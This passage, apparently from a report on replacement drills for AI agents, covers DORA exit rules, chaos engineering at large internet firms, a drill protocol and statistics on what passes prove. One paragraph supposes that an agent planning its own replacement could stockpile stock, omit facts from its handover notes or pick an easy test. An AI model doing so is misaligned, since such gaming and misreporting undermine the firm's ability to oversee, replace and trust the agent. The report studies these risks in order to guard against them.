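Financial firms have complained about the burden of these rules. When the ECB consulted on its cloud guide in 2024, industry bodies objected that parts of the draft went further than DORA. In October 2026, firms and other groups told the EU's financial services commissioner that DORA needed changes to be practical in daily use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026).

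The economic case against planning for every supplier is strong. Suppose a bank has 300 suppliers, a tested exit plan for each costs 40,000 a year, and the bank has a 1% chance each year of having to leave any given supplier suddenly. For 20 critical suppliers, a tested plan would save 10 million in a sudden exit, so each plan is worth 100,000 a year on average. For the other 280, a plan would save 200,000, so each is worth only 2,000 a year. Planning for all 300 would cost 12 million a year, including 11.2 million for the 280 less critical suppliers, whose plans are worth 560,000 in total.

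DORA is largely consistent with this argument, since it requires exit strategies only for services that support critical or important functions. People still disagree about which services those are and how realistic the tests should be. A full trial migration costs much more than a meeting to discuss one and carries its own risks. Tuominen reports that changes to computer systems were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025.

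The calculation also leaves out the benefits of an exit plan outside an emergency. A provider that knows its customer can leave may fix faults sooner or ask for less at renewal, which matters more for authority than for resilience. If a tested plan saved the bank 50,000 a year in fees from an ordinary supplier, it would pay for itself even if the bank never used it. Few suppliers outside the critical group are likely to charge enough to make such a saving possible. A plan could still be worthwhile for an AI agent that costs little but makes important choices, and a bank that ranks its suppliers only by the damage an outage would do could easily overlook that agent.

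## Replacement drills and what a pass proves

EU financial firms have a legal duty to test their exit plans, but a test could be anything from a meeting to a full migration. Large internet companies have more experience with realistic tests. Several deliberately switch off parts of a live service to see whether the rest keeps working. These exercises move work between data centres, not AI agents, but they are still good evidence of what a firm might learn from a replacement drill, in which it takes an agent out of service and has a substitute do its real work.

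### Switching off live systems

Netflix's Chaos Monkey picks running servers at random and shuts them down. It runs only in working hours, so that engineers are there if something breaks (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017, *Chaos Engineering*). Once a month, Netflix also rehearses the loss of a whole Amazon region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. Netflix cannot turn off Amazon's computers, so it simulates the outage by redirecting customers to other regions. The engineers predict that the number of people starting a video each second will barely change, and then try to disprove that prediction.

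Netflix built its regional backup after a seven-hour outage in 2012. *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* (Ramanujam, 2018) reports that moving customers to other regions used to take about 45 minutes, most of it spent waiting for extra servers to start. Netflix was already paying for that capacity, so it kept the servers running in reserve and cut the time to seven minutes.

Google's annual exercise, which O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates to 2006, also tests people and paperwork. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes a simulated earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters. The system for tracking approvals moved to another site without trouble, but all the important approvers were at headquarters, and only they could name replacements. The manufacturer could have the same problem if a substitute agent worked perfectly but the one manager who could approve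 its orders was on holiday.

In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found the plan the next time, and Google learned that the conference line held only 40. In another test, a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators without the usual approvers. An employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card because staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure.

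These exercises are expensive. Google's exercises occupied hundreds of staff for several days, caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company revenue. Dropbox, which stores customers' files, had a 47-minute outage in May 2020 when the program that moved its work between sites failed halfway through. Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022), in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, report that the company then gave the job to a team of seven and moved from quarterly to monthly exercises. In November 2021 it physically disconnected its main site for 30 minutes without reducing its overall availability. An earlier rehearsal in Dallas lasted only about four minutes because engineers had wrongly assumed that one of two buildings could run without the other.

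The strongest evidence that practice carries over to a real event comes from Uber. Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues (2026) report in *Uber's Failover Architecture* that the company ran 43 drills on its live service in 11 months. In January 2026 it had to move its traffic out of one of its two regions for 17 hours, and availability for core trips stayed at 99.97%. Uber achieved this partly by shutting down less important services, some for up to an hour. A central team of about 50 engineers led the work, but the new design also let the company give up about a million processor cores.

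Real failures exposed gaps in other companies' drills. In 2021, Facebook lost the network that connects its data centres, a failure it had never simulated in years of exercises, though the drills still helped its engineers restart the services safely (Facebook, 2021). *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later failure at Meta, Facebook's parent company. A faulty update made a control program shut down a component it depended on, so engineers could not reverse the update in the usual way. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy had "corrected a lot of our assumptions" at Google.

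Replacing an agent differs from switching to a backup data centre because the new agent makes its own choices, while the backup runs the same software. Netflix can also tell almost at once if customers cannot start a video, but a manufacturer may need months to discover that a new agent has picked an unreliable supplier.

### Exercises with AI providers

Published examples involving AI are more limited. GitLab, a software company, has an *AI Gateway* procedure for switching AI providers in about two to five minutes, compared with 30–60 minutes for an ordinary software update. In its example, engineers move from Google's cloud to Amazon's but keep using Claude Sonnet 4.6. That would help during an outage at Google, but not if Anthropic withdrew the model. Having a written procedure also doesn't mean that anyone has rehearsed it.

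tianpan.co's *The Provider Failover That Multiplied Your Incident Surface* (2026) argues that many backup AI providers exist only as a line in a settings file. Engineers spend months tuning prompts to the main model and test only that model, then add a second provider and call the system redundant. A few software teams have described small exercises in which they deliberately broke the connection to their main provider. One found a prompt that depended on OpenAI's formatting. These exercises tested single requests, so they didn't show whether a second agent could finish the first one's work.

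Some programmers practise working without AI. *No AI Fridays*, an essay from the web-software project HTMX that Global Nerdy links to, argues that if AI saves as much time as people believe, they can spare one day a week without it. The practice may preserve skill, but staff can leave the hardest tasks until Monday. A drill to test whether people can take over from AI therefore has to last longer than the work can be postponed. It may also be hard to staff, because some developers refuse to work without AI, according to The Next Web.

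### Four grades of drill

There is no published standard for grading replacement drills for AI agents. The four grades in the table adapt the internet companies' practice to the four questions about replaceability.

| Grade | What the manufacturer does | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paper exercise | Staff talk through a cancellation, with the contract and the list of logins in front of them | Whether the firm may dismiss the agent, as far as the written terms go |
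| Parallel run | A substitute proposes orders from the same information, but nobody sends them | Whether the substitute can do the work, and whether it would behave differently |
| Partial switch | The substitute places real orders for one group of parts | Whether it can do the work, and part of the cost and time |
| Full switch without notice | The old agent loses all access, and the substitute takes over every order | Whether the firm can stop the agent, whether the work continues, and what the change costs in money and time |

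A paper exercise is easy to run and can reveal that nobody knows who holds a login, but it can't show that the login works. The participants are also usually the people who know the plan best.

The parallel run gives the best comparison of the two agents' judgement, because both see the same orders. The manufacturer can also best measure the shared-fault fraction here. However, the substitute never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. If it proposes too few bearings on Monday, the incumbent's larger order still arrives, and on Tuesday the substitute starts again from a well-stocked warehouse.

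A partial switch removes that protection for a limited range of parts. It also allows a fair comparison if the manufacturer randomly assigns similar parts to each agent, much as Netflix can simulate a failure for only some users. But staff can still ask the old agent for help, and the substitute has not handled the full volume.

Only a full switch tests whether the manufacturer can manage without the old agent. It is a poor way to compare the agents' judgement, because the old agent is no longer making choices. A firm that wants to answer all four questions needs both a parallel run and a full switch.

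### A protocol for one agent

The following protocol is for a full switch, and all its numbers are invented. The manufacturer's agent places 4,000 orders a month with 40 suppliers, or about 200 orders each working day. Critical parts run out after about four days without deliveries.

1. *Fix the acceptable loss.* Before the drill, managers write down the limits for a pass and the conditions for stopping. Here they accept up to 80,000 in extra costs but no halt in production. They will stop the drill if any critical part falls below one day's stock. One person has the authority to stop it, and a drill that stops early counts as a failure.

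2. *Revoke the old agent's access.* Staff cancel its logins at the stock system, the bank and every supplier, then check that each one no longer works. They also ask suppliers whether any new orders have arrived from it. Majid warns against trusting a runtime's own account of what it has done, and would block an outdated worker at the point where requests leave the firm. Updating a database to say that the worker has stopped is not enough.

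3. *Hand over unfinished work.* At the moment of the switch, 160 orders are open. Suppliers have confirmed 150, managers have approved seven that nobody has sent, and the outcome of three is unknown. Staff ask the suppliers about those three before the substitute may order the same parts.

4. *Run long enough to meet rare tasks.* If one order in 1,000 involves an unusual customs form, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 200 a day, that takes 15 working days. Annual events need separate treatment, because a three-week drill in May will not include the supplier holidays in February. Staff can replay last February's orders for the substitute or schedule another drill then.

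5. *Record what happened.* This includes the time, errors and extra cost, as well as every occasion on which someone returned to the old agent, even for a single question. Staff also compare stock levels before and after. A firm can get through a short drill by using up its reserves, and would then run out of parts in a real exit.

6. *Bring the old agent back, if the firm still wants it.* This is a second handover, with its own open orders and risk of duplicates. Uber likewise treats the return to the original region as a procedure of its own.

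The invented results look like this:

| Measure | Limit for a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the old agent could place no orders | 15 minutes | 9 minutes at 39 suppliers, two days at one |
| Time until the substitute handled 190 orders a day | 3 working days | 2 working days |
| Orders with errors | 9% | 5% of 300 checked (95% range 3–8%) |
| Extra cost | 80,000 | 64,000 |
| Critical parts in stock at the end | 3 days' supply | 3.5 days' supply |
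| Halts in production | None | None |
| Returns to the old agent | None | 2 |

The manufacturer fails the drill, although production never stopped and the cost was within the limit. The staff had forgotten about a login that one supplier had issued. They also restored the old agent's access twice, once to ask why it avoided a certain supplier and once to ask when another closed for the holidays. A competent substitute was available, but the manufacturer still needed the old agent's memory. The manufacturer can now record those two facts in its own system, look for others like them, and repeat the drill.

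### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose every exit has the same unknown chance, *p*, of failing. The chance of passing *n* independent drills in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Passes with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
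| 59 | Just under 5% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the results don't rule out. The actual rate may be much lower. After a year of quarterly passes, the manufacturer still can't rule out that its plan fails half the time, since such a plan would pass four drills in a row about once in 16 attempts.

One failure in 12 drills raises the bound from 22% to 34%. A firm may want to leave out the failure because it has since corrected the cause. If it does, it should also leave out the earlier passes, because they tested the old arrangements as well.

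Few firms could collect 59 comparable passes, because that would take almost five years at one drill a month, and developers typically stop serving a model version after about 16 months. Sixteen passes give an upper bound of 17% on the failure rate. Basiri and colleagues recommend automating experiments and repeating them, because confidence in an old result declines as engineers change the system.

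Counting orders instead of drills doesn't solve this. The 3,000 orders in the invented drill are good evidence of how often the substitute makes purchasing errors, but the drill tests only once whether the manufacturer can revoke access, hand over open orders and get the substitute started.

The calculation also assumes that drills resemble real exits. Suppose the old provider cooperated in all 12 successful drills but would refuse to help in 30% of real exits. The drills give a 22% bound on the failure rate for cooperative exits and no information about the others. If every uncooperative exit could fail, the overall bound is 0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 45%.

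A failed drill is often more useful than a passed one. In the invented drill, one trial was enough to reveal the forgotten login. With so few trials, a firm gains more from looking for obstacles than from accumulating passes.

### How a pass can mislead

Managers may choose an easy date for a drill. A purchasing drill in a quiet week in August, with full warehouses, is a weak test of whether the manufacturer could manage an exit in December. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes how Facebook's engineers avoid this problem when they practise moving traffic out of a data centre. They vary the time of day and the length of each test, and choose the data centre that has gone longest without one. The manufacturer could draw its dates at random from the whole year, including busy periods.

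Advance notice has a similar effect, because staff can finish difficult orders early and cancel their holidays. After many planned exercises, Dropbox ran one with only an hour's warning. The manufacturer could likewise start with announced drills and move to surprise ones once it has corrected the obvious faults. Someone outside purchasing should choose the date.

The old provider's cooperation can also hide a dependence. Its engineers might export the agent's memory in an afternoon during a drill, but take weeks to answer an email after a dispute. The Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Claude, even though Anthropic was willing to keep the service running. To test a hostile exit, the manufacturer should forbid contact with the provider and let the substitute use only records already on the manufacturer's own systems.

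A firm might also ask the agent to plan its own replacement, since it knows the work best. The agent could then order extra stock before the drill, leave awkward facts out of its handover notes or choose a test that its successor will find easy. Even an agent with no wish to survive can distort the drill. If it overpays a supplier because it misreads the discount, it will not list that misreading in its notes. People, or an agent from another provider, should write the plan and check the notes against the firm's own records. The agent being replaced should not be able to work out the drill's date from its stock orders or calendar.

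If the substitute uses the same model as the incumbent, a pass shows only that the manufacturer can change the product around the model. Before a drill, the manufacturer should find out which model each agent uses and which cloud hosts it, and record whether it is testing an exit from the product, the model or the cloud. At least one drill should use a different model, chosen after a parallel run on orders that the incumbent got wrong.

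### When many customers leave at once

A manufacturer that runs a replacement drill alone has the substitute provider's spare capacity to itself. In a real withdrawal, thousands of other customers might apply for that capacity on the same day. Suppose one provider does 40% of all the work that firms give to AI agents, and the other providers can increase their output by 15%. If the first provider is withdrawn, the others can add only 9% of the original total, less than a quarter of the work it did. They couldn't take on the rest, even if every customer had passed its own drill.

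Internet companies already face this limit. Ramanujam explains that Netflix reserves enough capacity to cover the loss of one region, so it cannot use the same method if several regions have trouble at once. Uber considered renting extra computers only in an emergency, but Bansal and colleagues found that no large cloud provider could guarantee several hundred thousand processor cores within minutes. Customers who need more than their quota often wait several days for approval.

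One remedy is to reserve capacity in advance. Bansal and colleagues recommend negotiating for it, but add that cloud providers are reluctant to keep large amounts idle at an affordable price. The manufacturer should ask whether its substitute provider has promised the same spare capacity to other customers. It could also reserve only enough for the fifth of its orders that keeps production running, much as Uber gives priority to its most important services. Trained buyers or a model on the manufacturer's own computers would reduce its dependence on the provider's capacity.

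No single customer can test whether the whole market could cope, but a regulator can bring many firms into one exercise. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) simulated an infrastructure failure that would require the UK financial sector to shut down and restart. In April 2026, under its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* programme, the Bank launched a test of how the sector would handle disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. In a similar exercise for AI agents, a regulator could ask every firm to name its substitute and the capacity it would need, then ask the providers whether they could serve all the firms at once.

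### Whether drills are worth the cost

Drills improve the performance they measure. Facebook's first attempts to move traffic out of a data centre took more than ten hours, and later ones took less than 40 minutes. At Dropbox, the number of people needed for each exercise fell from 30 to fewer than five, and downtime fell from eight or nine minutes to four or five. Blohowiak (2018), in *Availability, Latency, and Cost*, recalls that regional moves at Netflix used to involve vice-presidents and now usually end with a short email saying that all is well.

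A drill is therefore a biased measure of how the firm would have coped without drilling, but a firm that wants authority over its agent should welcome the bias. In the original purchasing example, the manufacturer would tolerate up to 70,000 of harm a month before replacing the agent. Suppose that, in preparing for drills, it has already spent 400,000 of the 600,000 in one-off costs and shortened the transition from six months to one. The threshold falls to 32,500 a month. The improvement lasts only while the substitute's access, prompts and records stay up to date, so the firm has to keep practising.

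The number of drills worth running is still small. Suppose each drill costs 64,000 and has a 2% chance of causing a 500,000 halt in production, which brings its average cost to 74,000. Suppose also that the manufacturer has a 5% chance each year of suddenly losing its agent, which would cost 3 million without practice and 1 million with one drill a year. The annual drill then saves an average of 100,000 a year, more than its 74,000 cost. If four drills a year would cut the loss to 800,000, the three extra drills would cost 222,000 to save another 10,000. Reaching 59 passes would cost about 4.4 million, more than the loss the drills guard against.

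A manufacturer that passes a drill can tell the provider, which makes its threat to leave more believable. A failed drill would weaken that threat if the provider heard about it, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to keep the result private. It should still report the failure honestly to its board and to any regulator that relies on its exit plan.

The case for full switches is weakest where other people bear the risk. If a bank tests a substitute loan agent on real applicants, someone who is wrongly refused could lose a house. The bank can use parallel runs for most of the testing, then let the substitute handle a small share of real cases with a loan officer checking each decision. When Google's engineers already know that a service would not survive a test, they can record a failure without causing the outage, but they can record a pass only after running the test. A hospital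 or bank could apply the same rule to an agent that is too dangerous to remove, and record it as one that it cannot yet replace.
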